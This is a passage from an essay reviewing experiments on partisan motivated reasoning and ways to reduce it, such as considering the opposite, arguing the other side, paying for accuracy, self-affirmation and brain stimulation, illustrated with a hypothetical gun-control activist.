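In their preregistration, Lilley and Wheaton (2021) wrote that a benefit limited to the question people had already answered would suggest a demand effect rather than a real reduction in bias, since people might just feel obliged to repeat their answer. They expected this pressure to ease considerably within a week, so that any benefit remaining then would be real. By that test, a good part of the effect came from wanting to be consistent. Some of it may have been real, unless people remembered their earlier answers and still felt bound by them.

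Supposing a fact may suspend the bias for a while. Maria can admit that a finding of no rise in homicide would count against strict permit rules, because nobody is asserting it yet. Once somebody does, she has a position to defend. But people may also like to appear open-minded, to themselves as much as to anyone else, and a hypothetical answer is an easy way to do so. Lilley and Wheaton suggest that people with strong politics want to see themselves as open-minded as long as it doesn't clash too harshly with loyalty to their side.

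The failure to carry over to related questions fits this second explanation better. If Maria had sincerely worked out what the finding would imply, she should have been able to apply that reasoning to a related issue. But her bias could also have returned at full strength on every question where she hadn't already committed to an answer. Researchers could learn more by paying people to predict how others who share their politics react to the fact. People who say they would change their own minds but predict that their allies won't probably know that their hypothetical answers describe an ideal.

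Whichever explanation is right, the hypothetical answers count against the claim that invested people can't entertain an opposing view. Even someone who only wants to look open-minded has to work out which way an open-minded person would move. The participants could evidently work this out for an unwelcome fact, at least when they didn't have to accept it. But a single fact is much less to consider than a whole opposing case.

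### Considering the opposite

Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, compared two ways of getting people to step outside their view. The simpler one was to ask them to be fair. The other was to have them consider possibilities that conflict with what they currently believe, because the researchers thought that failing to do this causes several biases. They prompted it either with explicit instructions or with materials that made the opposite possibility more obvious.

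In two experiments, considering the opposite corrected bias more than an instruction to be as fair and unbiased as possible. In one, people evaluated new evidence on social issues, the task in which supporters and opponents of the death penalty had shown strong bias in 1979. In the other, people tested their impressions of someone's personality.

Maria's two homicide studies shared a flaw, but she noticed it only in the one she disliked. If someone tells her to be fair, she'll probably agree and change nothing, because she already feels that she reviewed the evidence fairly. Telling her to ask what she would have thought of the study she liked if it had found the opposite gives her a specific task, and the objection she overlooked is likely to come to mind.

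This fits Kunda's argument that wanting to be accurate helps only people who know a better method and can use it. It also fits the disconfirmation model. Maria can find the flaw but looks for it only when a conclusion bothers her. Imagining the opposite result gives her a reason to look for it in a study she likes.

Lord and colleagues give a reason to doubt that the participants were merely doing what the researchers wanted. An instruction to be fair puts more pressure on people to please the researchers, since it practically tells them how to behave, but it worked less well. The experiments on assigned sides produced a similar contrast. Writing down the weaknesses of their own case removed the bias in one study of mock negotiators, while a reminder to think like a neutral observer had no clear effect on Spamann's law students.

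The evidence is not very strong, however. Lord and colleagues had 150 participants across both experiments, so chance could easily affect comparisons between several sets of instructions. A specific, plausible procedure can also still fail. In 2013, Fernbach and colleagues found that people became less extreme after trying to explain step by step how a policy would work, supposedly because they realized how little they knew. *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation* reports three replications, with 306, 405 and 343 participants, that found no statistically significant key effects.

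Considering the opposite also teaches people very little about their opponents. Maria can imagine that a study came out the other way without knowing why anyone wants to carry a gun, so the strategy may help her judge evidence more fairly but make her no better at stating the case for concealed carry.

### Writing for the other side

People who write an essay against their own view have to come up with reasons for the other side. Psychologists have used such essays for decades to test cognitive dissonance theory, which predicts that people who freely agree to write the essay will move towards the position they defended. People who had no choice should change less, because they have an excuse for writing it.

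In the largest test of this theory, *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024) recruited 4,898 participants at 39 laboratories in 19 countries. They told students that their university was considering an unpopular policy, in most places a rise in tuition fees. Some students had up to five minutes to write three short paragraphs in favour of it, supposedly for the committee that would decide. The experimenter stressed to half of these students that they were free to refuse. A third group proposed other topics for the university to look into.

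| Task | Support for the policy afterwards (1 to 9) | Change since an earlier session |
|---|---|---|
| Argue for the policy, free to refuse | 2.60 | +1.00 |
| Argue for the policy, no choice stressed | 2.66 | +0.97 |
| Propose other topics, free to refuse | 2.14 | +0.47 |

Students who argued for the policy became a little less hostile to it, shifting about half a point more than students who wrote about something else, but they still disliked it. Stressing that they could refuse made students feel freer but didn't affect how much their attitudes shifted.

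Students who argued for the policy felt more uncomfortable and conflicted while writing. But among those who were free to refuse, the most uncomfortable students liked the policy least, which doesn't fit well with the idea that people change their attitudes to relieve discomfort. Perhaps the students just came across decent reasons for higher fees that they hadn't considered. Vaidis and colleagues couldn't rule this out, though they still think acting against one's attitude may matter.

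Some defenders of the theory objected that the students whose freedom to choose wasn't emphasized had felt fairly free anyway, so the experiment hadn't compared freedom with compulsion. In *When Replication Fails*, Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024) replied that nine earlier studies had been taken as support for the theory although their "low choice" participants felt even freer. They also found that most earlier essay experiments were very small, often with 10 to 25 people per group; the experiment that the 39 laboratories used as their model had 10 per group.

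How the students wrote is more relevant to whether people can entertain an opposing view than why their attitudes changed. Independent raters checked whether any student had refused the task, included an argument for their own side, or failed to provide one for the other. About nine in ten of those who had to argue for higher fees did as the researchers asked, even though most students have a financial interest in low ones. The raters also scored how persuasive the essays were, which might have shown how well the students understood the case, but Vaidis and colleagues left those scores for later analysis. Another limitation is that a student's interest in fees is not much like belonging to a political movement.

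A stranger way to get people to defend a view they reject is to convince them that they hold it. *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018) describes two experiments. In the first, the researchers asked 140 people for their opinions on prominent political issues and secretly altered some of the answers to indicate the opposite position. They found that people's attitudes could change lastingly when they believed the altered answers were their own and made up reasons for them.

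People who can explain why they hold a view they rejected a few minutes ago evidently already had access to reasons for it. They may usually fail to use those reasons because they know the view belongs to the other side. But the people most easily fooled into defending a view they rejected probably care least about the issue. Maria would surely notice if a survey recorded her as a supporter of concealed carry, so the trick tells us less about her than about neighbours who care less about the issue.

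### Passing for an opponent as an exercise

Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2025), in *The Ideological Turing Test for moderation of issue-based affective animosity*, turned Caplan's test into a game in which people had to sound as if they held the view they were arguing for. A student who writes in favor of a fee rise doesn't have to do that. Their final sample was 203 people recruited from a university's experiment pools and courses. They first asked for participants' views on divisive issues such as abortion law, then randomly assigned each person to argue either for their own side of an issue or for the opposite one.

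In the debate version, participants prepared for 25 minutes and then argued with a partner in an anonymous online chat. In the writing version, they prepared and wrote a statement without an opponent. Other participants read the chats and statements and judged who had the better argument and who was only pretending to hold their position. To win, a participant had to be judged both more convincing in argument and more believable as a sincere supporter. Half of the payment or course credit was for taking part, 37.5% depended on winning, and 12.5% depended on judging other people correctly.

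Gamba and colleagues asked participants for their opinion on the issue and how warmly they felt towards someone who disagreed with them about it. They measured both before the exercise, right after it, and about two weeks later. The table shows the results for people who argued the opposite side. Positive numbers mean warmer feelings, or an opinion closer to the opponents' or to the middle. An asterisk marks estimates that the researchers could distinguish from zero.

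| | Change right after | Change two weeks later | Advantage over arguing one's own side, right after | Same advantage, two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth, writing | 0.45* | −0.15 | 0.56* | −0.13 |
| Warmth, debate | 0.26* | 0.37* | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| Opinion, writing | 0.91* | 0.73* | 0.79* | 0.79* |
| Opinion, debate | 0.61* | 0.50* | 0.42* | 0.21 |

Opinions are on a five-point scale, so 0.91 is nearly a full step. The warmth figures are harder to interpret because the paper describes a scale from 0 to 100 but also treats the answers as ordered categories. The share of people whose feelings improved is easier to interpret. It fell from about 60% to 38% in the two weeks after writing for the other side, but rose from the mid-40s to about 50% after debating for it.

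Gamba and colleagues conclude that writing reduces hostility immediately but only debating keeps it down. The first two columns of the table support this, but they only compare people with their earlier selves. Because people were randomly assigned a side, comparing them with those who argued their own side is a better test. In the debates, people who argued the opposite side were not detectably warmer towards their opponents at either point than those who argued their own. A civil, anonymous conversation may have warmed people towards their opponents whichever side they argued. The debates had enough participants to detect a large advantage from arguing the opposite side, but could easily have missed a modest one.

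A more serious problem with comparing writing and debate is that the researchers didn't randomly assign people to one or the other. They held the debates in the autumn of 2023 and the spring of 2024, and the writing sessions in the autumn of 2024, shortly after an American presidential election. The participants in the two periods were similar in background and politics, but an election can easily change how people feel about their opponents in the following weeks. The timing of the sessions could therefore explain why the effect of writing faded. The writing exercise also had only 50 participants.

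The evidence that opinions change is stronger. Both comparisons right after the exercise favoured arguing the opposite side, and for writing the advantage was just as large two weeks later. This fits what Little and Nunnari and the debating researchers found, that people come to favour whichever side they have to argue. When the assigned side is the opposing one, the same bias makes people more moderate. They may be no better at weighing evidence, since they have only been looking for reasons to support the other side. The changes in debate partners' views were unrelated to each other, which suggests that people mainly persuaded themselves.

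The test's judges also provided a rough measure of understanding. If people change their minds because they have grasped the other side's case, those who argued it most convincingly should change most. But Gamba and colleagues found that people whom the judges picked for the best argument or for seeming authentic didn't become reliably warmer or more moderate than the rest. These estimates also include people who argued for their own side and had no trouble seeming authentic, so they can't show whether imitating an opponent well goes with a change of mind.

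The researchers also didn't check whether the exercise made anyone better at the task. After an hour of defending concealed carry, Maria might have a milder opinion of permit rules but no better idea of what gun owners think, or the other way round. To find out, someone would have to ask her to make the case for concealed carry before and after the exercise, and have gun owners judge both versions. Getting people like her to take part may be harder. Depending on the group, an estimated 16% to 33% of participants said they would probably or definitely do the exercise again without pay or credit.

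## Paying for accuracy, affirming the self, and professional training

Arguing for an opponent gives people new reasons to consider. Researchers have also tried to change what people want when they reason. If Maria judges studies of gun laws unfairly because she gains nothing by being right and finds it painful to be wrong, paying her for being right or making it less painful to be wrong might help.

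### Paying for correct answers

In 1988, at the end of Ronald Reagan's presidency, a national survey asked Americans whether unemployment had got better or worse since 1980. Unemployment had fallen from 7.1% to 5.5%, but only about 30% of strong Democrats said it had got better, compared with over 80% of strong Republicans. In *You Cannot be Serious*, Prior, Sood and Khanna (2013) asked whether partisans believe the answers they give to questions like this.

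Two nationally representative surveys, which 618 people completed in 2004 and 1,511 in 2008, included experiments on accuracy. Each survey had five factual questions about economic conditions, such as the unemployment rate and the size of the federal debt. In 2004, a random group earned $1 for every correct answer. In 2008, a third of the participants earned $2 per correct answer, and another third earned nothing extra but read that it was "really important" to answer as accurately as they could. The money and the appeal each cut the difference between Democrats' and Republicans' answers by about half. Neither gave people any information about the economy, so many must have already had a less partisan answer in mind or been able to work one out.

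John Bullock and three colleagues got similar results in two experiments published in 2015. According to Mother Jones' *Using Cash Rewards to Make Partisans Less Partisan* (2013), paying for correct answers reduced the gap between the parties by about 55% and 60% on average. Bullock's team also paid people a smaller amount for answering "don't know". Nieman Lab (2013) reports that roughly half of the responses then became "don't know".

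If a survey pays $1 for a correct answer and 30 cents for "don't know", someone who wants as much money as possible should answer only if she thinks she has more than a 30% chance of being right. If she takes the 30 cents, she is more or less admitting that she would have been guessing, though a cautious person might take it even if she was fairly confident. In an ordinary survey she would have guessed anyway, probably in a way that flattered her party, and the researchers would have recorded the guess as her belief.

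In four experiments with 3,364 Americans, Steve Rathje and three other psychologists (2023) asked participants whether each of 16 headlines was accurate. Half of the headlines appealed to Democrats and half to Republicans, and half of each set were true. Some participants could earn 50 cents for getting 13 right or $1 for getting 15 right. To measure partisan bias, the researchers took the headlines a person called true and subtracted the number that appealed to the other party from the number that appealed to the person's own. Payment reduced the average bias from 1.91 to 1.31, or by 31%, in the first experiment, and by about 30% across the experiments.

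Most of this change came from true headlines that favored the other side. The table shows the percentage of these headlines that participants judged true in the three experiments for which the researchers report comparable figures. The accuracy message said that other people value accuracy, that sharing false content damages one's reputation, and that participants would receive feedback on their answers.

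| | No incentive | Accuracy message | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 38% | not tested | 52% |
| Experiment 2 | 38% | not tested | 56% |
| Experiment 4 | 35% | 44% | 49% |

Payment didn't make people noticeably better at rejecting false headlines, including those that favored their own side. Their total scores therefore rose only a little, from 10.4 to 11.0 out of 16 in the first experiment. Belief in false headlines that favored the other side rose much less than belief in true ones, so people weren't just accepting everything from that side more readily.

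Rathje and colleagues also report that payment closed about half of the gap in accuracy between conservatives and liberals. But they compared conservatives who could earn money with liberals who couldn't. Payment helped liberals too, so it would have closed less of the gap if both groups could have earned money.

In the second experiment, some participants earned money for picking out headlines that members of their own party would like. Those who were rewarded for both this and accuracy weren't clearly better at telling true headlines from false ones than people who got no reward. Their situation is closer to Maria's ordinary one than a bonus for accuracy alone would be, since her friends reward her for sharing what they like.

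*Partisan belief in new misinformation is resistant to accuracy incentives* reports a similar effect of payment, although its results seem at first to contradict these. The researchers took 20 little-known findings from social science, reversed half of them, and asked American liberals and conservatives which were true. Payment removed between 22% and 34% of the partisan differences, which is about what Rathje's team found, but the researchers emphasise the 66% to 78% that remained. The two teams disagree less about how much payment does than about which part of the result is important.

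The new experiments show that small payments don't fully explain why so much bias remains. In the first, participants could gain or lose 10 cents per answer. The second raised this to $1.50, but the payments reduced bias no more than in the first. Participants' remaining bias cost them an average of $7.20, more than half of the bonus they could have earned. A larger prize, €50 instead of €5, didn't reduce the debaters' bias either.

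A third experiment tested whether people relied on their politics when they were unsure of an answer. In one condition, calling a true statement true earned 50 cents, calling a false one true cost $1.50, and calling a statement false earned and cost nothing. Participants could therefore expect to gain by calling a statement true only if they were more than 75% sure. People who were guessing should have called nearly everything false, but substantial partisan bias remained. Participants seem to have been quite confident, unlike the people who took the money for "don't know". Perhaps most people realise that they don't know the size of the federal debt, while a claim about immigrants or taxes can sound obviously right to someone who has never seen any evidence for it.

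Payment is less likely to help when people can't find the right answer. Chung, Govindan and Pechenkina (2022), in *The effect of incentives on motivated numeracy amidst COVID-19*, gave 3,050 Americans a table like the one in the handgun experiment, but about Covid cases in cities with and without mask mandates. Before seeing the table, two thirds learned that a correct answer would earn them $1. About 42% answered correctly with or without this offer, as Kunda's account would predict.

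It's less clear whether payment made the participants less biased. Among those who weren't offered it, accuracy rose by 5.6 percentage points for each standard deviation by which the data better suited their politics. Payment appeared to reduce this advantage by 4.2 points, but the margin of error was about 5 points, so it may have removed all of the bias or none of it. In an unplanned analysis, Chung and colleagues found that payment reduced bias among conservatives by 24 to 30 points and increased it by 15 points among liberals who were good with numbers. They suggest that incentives may affect the two sides differently on some issues. That is possible, but researchers who divide a sample by both politics and skill after seeing the results will often find a striking difference somewhere.

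### Saying it and believing it

When payment makes an answer less partisan, it may have changed what the person says or how the person thinks. Suppose a survey asks Maria's brother how unemployment changed under a Democratic president he despised. He may know that it fell but say that it rose, to show his opinion of the president. This is the plainest form of expressive responding, which Bullock's team called partisan "cheerleading". Or he may not know, and guess that it rose because such a bad president must have been bad for jobs. If offered a dollar for a correct answer, he might think a little longer and remember that two of his neighbours found work that year.

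In both cases, a researcher would see a partisan answer become less partisan when money is at stake. But in the first case, the respondent had no false belief, and the survey made him look more biased than he was. In the second, he engaged in motivated reasoning and would probably do the same in the voting booth, where nobody pays him for accuracy.

Some people misreport their beliefs. After Donald Trump's inauguration in 2017, the political scientists Brian Schaffner and Samantha Luks showed Americans photographs of the crowds there and at Barack Obama's, and asked which was larger. About 15% of Republicans chose Trump's crowd, which was obviously smaller, compared with 4% of Democrats. It's hard to see how they could have reasoned their way to that answer while looking at the pictures.

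Kabir Khanna and Gaurav Sood tried to separate what people say from what they think by changing when people heard about the money. They gave people Kahan's problem about banning concealed handguns, then took the data away. They then told a randomly chosen group that they would earn 10 cents for a correct answer, when it was too late to study the numbers more carefully. Khanna and Sood later added a similar but easier problem about raising the minimum wage. The table shows how many percentage points more often people answered correctly when the right answer was congenial.

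| | Without payment | With payment |
|---|---|---|
| Opponents of concealed carry | 14.4 | −3.9 |
| Supporters of concealed carry | 12.0 | 13.9 |
| Opponents of a higher minimum wage | 27.3 | 16.3 |

A ten-cent payment removed the bias among people who share Maria's view of guns, mainly because more of them reported the uncongenial result correctly. It had no effect on people who share her brother's view. (Supporters of a higher minimum wage were more accurate when the answer was uncongenial, whether or not they were paid, which motivated reasoning can't explain.) In another experiment, everyone saw an uncongenial table about handguns. Payment raised accuracy from 26% to 33% among opponents of concealed carry but again made no difference among supporters.

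Chung and colleagues compare their uneven results with these, but the patterns are nearly opposite. Payment helped the more liberal side in the handgun problem, but mostly helped conservatives in the mask problem. So neither experiment provides much evidence about which side is more sincere.

The late announcement suggests that part of the bias in Kahan's original experiment arose after people had finished looking at the numbers. It doesn't completely isolate lying, because someone who never worked out the answer has to guess, and money may make him guess with less regard for his politics. Khanna and Sood also asked participants to recall the numbers, and found no sign that they better remembered data that agreed with their politics.

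Participants then rated how convincing and well done the handgun study was, on a scale from 0 to 10. Without payment, the ratings hardly depended on whether the result was congenial. Among participants who were offered payment and reported the result correctly, supporters of concealed carry rated a congenial study 1.05 points higher than an uncongenial one, and opponents rated it 1.39 points higher. Maria might earn 10 cents by correctly reporting that the table shows crime rising after a ban, and then give the study a low rating, which wouldn't affect her payment.

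This evidence is only suggestive, because people who answer correctly aren't a random group and the differences were much smaller and less certain among everyone who had the offer. Still, reporting an unwelcome finding more honestly doesn't necessarily mean giving it more weight.

The political scientist Matthew Graham has since reanalysed the original data from 44 American studies of expressive responding, with about 71,000 respondents. Without any treatment, Democrats' and Republicans' average answers differed by about 19% of the length of the scale. Treatments meant to reduce expressive responding cut this gap by a quarter, to about 14%. Payment did somewhat better than the other common methods, cutting partisan bias by about a third. This is less than the half that Prior and colleagues found, but they asked about the economy, where the evidence for expressive responding is among the strongest.

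Graham found little sign that the strongest partisans distort their answers most, as they should if people do it out of loyalty. Treatment reduced the gap between the parties by 17% among people who only leaned towards a party, 27% among weak partisans and 21% among strong ones. More educated people weren't more prone to expressive responding either, though they should be better at telling which answer flatters their party. These results fit poorly with both the idea that people are cheerleading and the idea that they reason their way to a loyal answer.

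Graham also looked at list experiments, in which people say how many statements on a list they agree with, but not which ones. This format lets them conceal an embarrassing belief, but it had no detectable effect on partisan bias. Perhaps people who misreport do so because they enjoy it, not because they worry about what an interviewer will think.

There is also no good evidence that larger payments have a larger effect. In July 2020, Peterson and Iyengar (2022) offered some Americans 25 cents or $1 per correct answer to questions about Covid-19. Graham found no convincing sign that the larger sum worked better. In his analysis, Covid-19 was also one of the topics with the weakest evidence of expressive responding, although Peterson and Iyengar had reason to expect many insincere answers, since people in real danger might process information carefully and still repeat their party's line in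 a survey.

So most of the partisan gap remains when people are paid for accuracy, and the part that disappears reflects an unknown mixture of insincerity, lazy guessing and motivated reasoning. People may also give the answers they think the researchers want. The accuracy message in Rathje's fourth experiment makes this less likely to be the whole explanation, because it worked without payment for matching the fact-checkers, although it did promise feedback. The remaining gap may also come from differing prior beliefs rather than motivated reasoning. In the formula for the pull of identity, payment should increase the weight on accuracy, but nobody knows by how much.

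### Self-affirmation

The psychologist Claude Steele proposed in 1988 that people need to see themselves as good and competent overall, and that they can protect this self-image in more than one way. If Maria accepted that strict permit rules don't save lives, she might feel like a fool who had wasted years of weekends. She can avoid that feeling by rejecting the evidence. But according to Steele's theory, she could also ease it by thinking about something else she is proud of, such as how well she has looked after her father. Feeling secure about that would make it easier for her to accept being wrong about guns.

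Self-affirmation is an exercise based on this idea. Participants usually pick their most important value from a list and write about a time when it mattered to them and made them feel good about themselves. The value is unrelated to the issue they will be asked about. In Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler's version, the comparison group instead wrote down what they had eaten and drunk in the past 48 hours.

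The early results were encouraging. Geoffrey Cohen, Joshua Aronson and Steele found in 2000 that affirmation reduced motivated reasoning about controversial political issues. In 2007, Cohen and other colleagues reported three more experiments, one on openness to information about the September 11 attacks and two on abortion. In one of the abortion experiments, pro-choice students decided how much to concede to the other side. The effect of affirmation depended on whether the researchers had reminded the students of their convictions.

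These three experiments had 43, 35 and 39 participants. They compared affirmation with an exercise in which students described a time they had failed to live up to an important value. Some of the difference may therefore have come from that exercise making students feel bad and, as a result, more stubborn.

In *Blank slates or closed minds?* (2014), Nyhan and Reifler reported that affirmation "substantially" reduced false beliefs in three experiments they ran. In the final manuscript, *The roles of information deficits and identity threat* (2017), they called the findings on affirmation "more equivocal". The table shows why they were hopeful at first. It gives the estimated share of people who got the direction of a trend wrong, among those given no information about it.

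| Topic | Group | Not affirmed | Affirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks in Iraq after the American troop increase (they fell) | Supporters of withdrawing from Iraq | 56% | 40% |
| Jobs under Obama in 2010 (they rose) | Critics of his economic record who thought the economy the most important issue | 93% | 69% |
| Global temperatures over 30 years (they rose) | Republicans without a strong attachment to the party | 49% | 29% |

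If these effects are real, some people are partly aware of uncomfortable facts and can admit them once they feel secure. In the jobs experiment, the affirmed critics also took about five seconds longer to answer, possibly because they were thinking harder.

But the effect appeared in a different group each time. On the question about jobs, Nyhan and Reifler found no effect among Obama's critics as a whole, so they looked separately at those who cared most about the economy. On the question about temperatures, they had expected strong Republicans to feel the most threatened, but affirmation alone seemed to help only other Republicans. Testing enough groups will produce an effect in one of them by chance.

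Affirmation also failed to make people consistently more receptive to new information. Showing them a graph of the true figures worked better, reducing false answers in all three experiments. Among supporters of withdrawal from Iraq, false answers fell to 33% with the graph alone, compared with 38% for those who got both the graph and the affirmation exercise.

Other researchers had also been getting disappointing results, many of them unpublished. In 2018, Benjamin Lyons asked colleagues for any studies they had of self-affirmation and politics, whatever the results, and included every one he received. Eight teams, including Nyhan and Reifler, contributed 11 experiments. Lyons, Farhart and colleagues published them together in 2022 in *Self-Affirmation and Identity-Driven Political Behavior*.

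| Outcome | Participants |
|---|---|
| Belief in conspiracy theories that suit one's own side | 3,799 |
| Hostility towards the other party | 1,345 |
| Attitudes and beliefs about climate change | 696 |
| Number of attacks in Iraq | 525 |
| Credibility of news about climate change | 455 |
| Extremity of beliefs about immigration, and feeling that they are superior | 400 |
| Risks and benefits of biofuels | 274 |
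| Number of jobs under Obama | 247 |
| Global temperatures and their causes | 244 |
| Feelings about the other party and tolerance of it | 204 |
| Blame for a mining spill | 130 |

(For Iraq, jobs and temperatures, these are the participants who also received information about the trend.)

Affirmation had no overall effect in any of the experiments. Steele's theory predicts an effect mainly among people who feel threatened, so the teams also checked whether affirmation worked better for strong partisans and others with more to lose. On outcomes scaled from 0 to 1, the pooled difference in effect was 0.00, with a margin of error of about 0.01. Lyons and colleagues warn against relying too heavily on an average of such different outcomes, but the separate results also give little support for the prediction. Only one of 23 estimates clearly showed the predicted effect, and we'd expect about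 one such result by chance from that many tests. It came from 122 people in the climate experiment.

The earlier successes now look less convincing. Most of those that Lyons and colleagues list had fewer than 250 participants, which is very few for showing that an exercise works on some people and not on others. Researchers conventionally count a p-value below 0.05 as statistically significant, and three experiments by Kevin Binning and colleagues on opinions of Obama produced values of 0.050, 0.047 and 0.043. A solid effect would usually produce some much smaller values. A run of results this close to the threshold is more typical of a field in which failed studies go unpublished.

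A defender of the theory can reply that the 11 experiments weren't exact repeats of the old ones. Perhaps affirmation works only when people feel threatened at the time, and asking them about politics isn't threatening enough. The teams also generally had no way to check whether the exercise had made anyone feel more secure, so it may have failed to do that, which would leave the theory untested. Large, exact repeats of the original experiments could settle this. Until then, a narrow effect remains possible for people whose convictions are under direct attack, but there is little reason to expect a few minutes of writing about family or kindness to make partisans more open-minded.

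Self-affirmation might even strengthen people's existing views. An earlier study by Anne-Marie van Prooijen and colleagues found that affirmation made people with green views more constructive about the environment and people with the contrary view less so. Feeling good about themselves may make it easier for people to admit a mistake, but it may also make them surer that they haven't made one.

The failures are weaker evidence about identity-protective cognition than they may seem, because in Kahan's theory Maria is protecting her place among her friends. Writing an essay about how well she looks after her father may raise her opinion of herself, but her friends will still be annoyed if she publicly supports concealed carry.

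### Judges

Professional training might work better than a bonus or a writing exercise. Judges, for example, spend years practising setting their own preferences aside. In 2016, Kahan and other colleagues published an experiment with 253 sitting American judges and 800 members of the public. The judges' opinions on climate change, marijuana legalisation and other contested issues divided along the same cultural lines as the public's.

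The participants also applied ambiguous laws to particular cases. In one, they had to decide whether leaving reusable water containers in a desert reserve counted as littering. Some participants read that the containers were for migrants crossing the border illegally, and others that they were for workers building a border fence. The law was the same in both versions, so the purpose of the containers shouldn't have mattered. The public's answers varied with their cultural values, but the judges' answers didn't.

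The researchers ran the same test on 217 lawyers, whose results resembled the judges', and 284 law students, who were only modestly less biased than the public. If training explains the difference, a few years of law school apparently aren't enough. But nobody assigned these people to their careers at random, and students who can't keep their politics out of a legal argument may be less likely to become successful lawyers, let alone judges. The sample of 253 judges is also too small to rule out a small bias.

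Legal training also doesn't protect people against every directional goal, since the lawyers favoured their imaginary client, Harrison West. The two findings are compatible, because lawyers are supposed to take their client's side, while judges are supposed to be impartial. Interpreting a statute also comes with rules about which considerations count, so a judge who wants to be fair knows what to ignore. Judges have no such familiar rules for deciding what to think about the climate, and on that subject they were as divided as the public.

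Judges seem to keep this discipline without a reminder or a bonus. By contrast, the experiments on payment measured people's answers while the money was on offer, and Nyhan and Reifler measured beliefs in the same survey as the writing exercise. We don't know whether payment or the exercise would make any difference a week later. Even within a single session, paying Rathje's participants to judge headlines accurately only slightly improved their choices about which ones to share, which they weren't paid for.

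The judges' impartiality may last a whole career, but it appears to be confined to legal questions. A judge could interpret a concealed-handgun law fairly and still be as partisan as Maria or her brother about whether it prevents murders.

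## What brain imaging and brain stimulation show

Some neuroscientists have tried to change how people respond to unwelcome information by stimulating part of the brain for less than a minute. They choose which part to stimulate based partly on imaging studies, which record where the brain is more active while people do a task.

### Liberals in a scanner

Kaplan, Gimbel and Harris (2016), in *Neural correlates of maintaining one's political beliefs in the face of counterevidence*, scanned 40 strongly liberal people from the Los Angeles area. Each participant read 16 statements that they had already said they strongly agreed with. Eight were political, such as "Abortion should be legal", and eight were non-political, such as "Thomas Edison invented the light bulb". After each statement, they read five short challenges to it, then rated their belief again on a seven-point scale.

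Belief in the political statements fell by an average of 0.31 points, compared with 1.28 for the non-political ones. About seven weeks later, 34 of the participants rated the statements again. Their belief was still 0.20 points below its original level for the political statements and 0.75 points below for the others.

Challenges to people's political beliefs produced more activity in the default mode network than challenges to their non-political beliefs did. This network is a set of connected regions that are active when people think about themselves, among other things. Challenges to non-political beliefs produced more activity in the orbitofrontal cortex and the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, two regions that seem to help people replace something they have learned. Across all the statements, people held more firmly to a belief when challenges to it produced less activity in the orbitofrontal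 cortex and more in the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, which helps regulate unpleasant emotions.

Increased activity in the default mode network may be only weak evidence that the liberals resisted because the challenges threatened their identity. The network is also active when people search their memories, and people with strong political views have probably heard many of the challenges before and remember replies to them. Suppose, to use made-up numbers, that the network becomes more active 80% of the time when people are thinking about their identity and 60% of the time when they are only remembering a rebuttal. The likelihood ratio is then 80/60, or 1.33, so someone who thought the two explanations equally likely before seeing the scans would now give the identity explanation a probability of 57%.

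Even if the liberals were thinking about who they are, those thoughts may not have caused the resistance. Maria might reject an argument for concealed carry because she knows a good answer to it, and then feel pleased to be the sort of person who supports gun control. A scan averaged over many such moments couldn't show whether the rejection or the feeling came first.

Most of the political statements were about what the government should do, while most of the nonpolitical ones were factual claims, which are easier to refute. Kaplan and colleagues had also deliberately exaggerated or distorted some of the challenges. For example, they told participants that Russia had nearly twice as many active nuclear weapons as the United States, when it had fewer. People who follow politics were more likely to notice such errors, and anyone who did was right not to be persuaded by them.

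The evidence about emotion is weaker than the evidence about the default mode network. People who changed their minds less had more activity in the amygdala and in one part of the insula, two regions involved in emotion. This would fit Edwards and Smith's finding that people with strong feelings attack opposing arguments more. However, the correlations were modest (about 0.36 and 0.35), and the researchers measured resistance by how little people changed their non-political beliefs, because the political ones had hardly changed. Neither region was more active during political challenges than during non-political ones. The amygdala also helps people judge whether to trust someone, so its activity may partly reflect reasonable doubts about the challenges.

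### Stimulation and bad news

Researchers can test whether a brain region contributes to resistance by changing its activity. Transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS) uses a rapidly changing magnetic field at the scalp to raise or lower activity in the brain area beneath it. The version used in the experiments below takes 40 seconds and is meant to lower activity for about an hour.

*Selectively altering belief formation in the human brain* (Sharot, Kanai and colleagues, 2012) used brain stimulation to study how 30 people respond to bad news about themselves. The researchers randomly assigned ten people to stimulation of the left inferior frontal gyrus, a region towards the front of the brain, and ten to stimulation of the same region on the right. The other ten received stimulation at a control site at the back of the head.

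Participants then estimated their own risk of 40 misfortunes, such as robbery and Alzheimer's disease. After each estimate, they saw how often the event happens to people like them. The researchers counted a true figure lower than the estimate as good news and a higher one as bad news. Participants later estimated every risk again. The table shows how many percentage points, on average, their estimates moved towards the true figure.

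| Site of stimulation | After good news | After bad news |
|---|---|---|
| Left inferior frontal gyrus | 13.0 | 15.0 |
| Right inferior frontal gyrus | 14.3 | 6.7 |
| Back of the head | 13.2 | 8.9 |

The two comparison groups changed their estimates more after good news than after bad news, but the group stimulated on the left responded about equally to both. That group didn't remember the figures any better than the others did. Stimulation seems to have made them use bad news more, without affecting how they used good news.

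With ten people per group, the result could easily depend on a few individuals. The bias that stimulation supposedly removed also appeared mostly in the half of trials where participants in the comparison groups estimated the chance that a misfortune would *not* happen to them. When the control group estimated the chance that it would happen, their estimates moved 9.7 points after good news and 8.9 after bad news. Sharot and colleagues found no significant sign that the effect of stimulation depended on the wording, but such a small experiment would probably have missed such a difference.

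This experiment measured how people use unwelcome evidence, so it is more relevant to opposing views than a measure of hostility would be. But the evidence was unwelcome only because people don't want to be robbed. The participants weren't defending a political position, and no group would have thought less of them for accepting the figures.

### The dispute over the belief-updating task

Other psychologists doubt that the task measures a bias. Shah, Harris and colleagues (2016) argue in *A pessimistic view of optimistic belief updating* that the usual pattern is a statistical artifact, and they found no evidence of optimistic updating in five experiments of their own.

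One of their objections is that the task can classify good news as bad. Suppose Maria thinks that 40% of people like her will be robbed at some point, but puts her own risk at 10% because she rarely goes out at night. She learns that the true average is 30%. The task counts this as bad news because 30% is higher than her estimate of her own risk, even though she has just learned that robbery is rarer than she thought.

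To see how she should respond, we can compare her odds with the average person's:

1. Her own odds of being robbed are 1 to 9, and she thinks the average person's are 2 to 3. Her odds are therefore one sixth of the average.
2. The true average of 30% means odds of 3 to 7.
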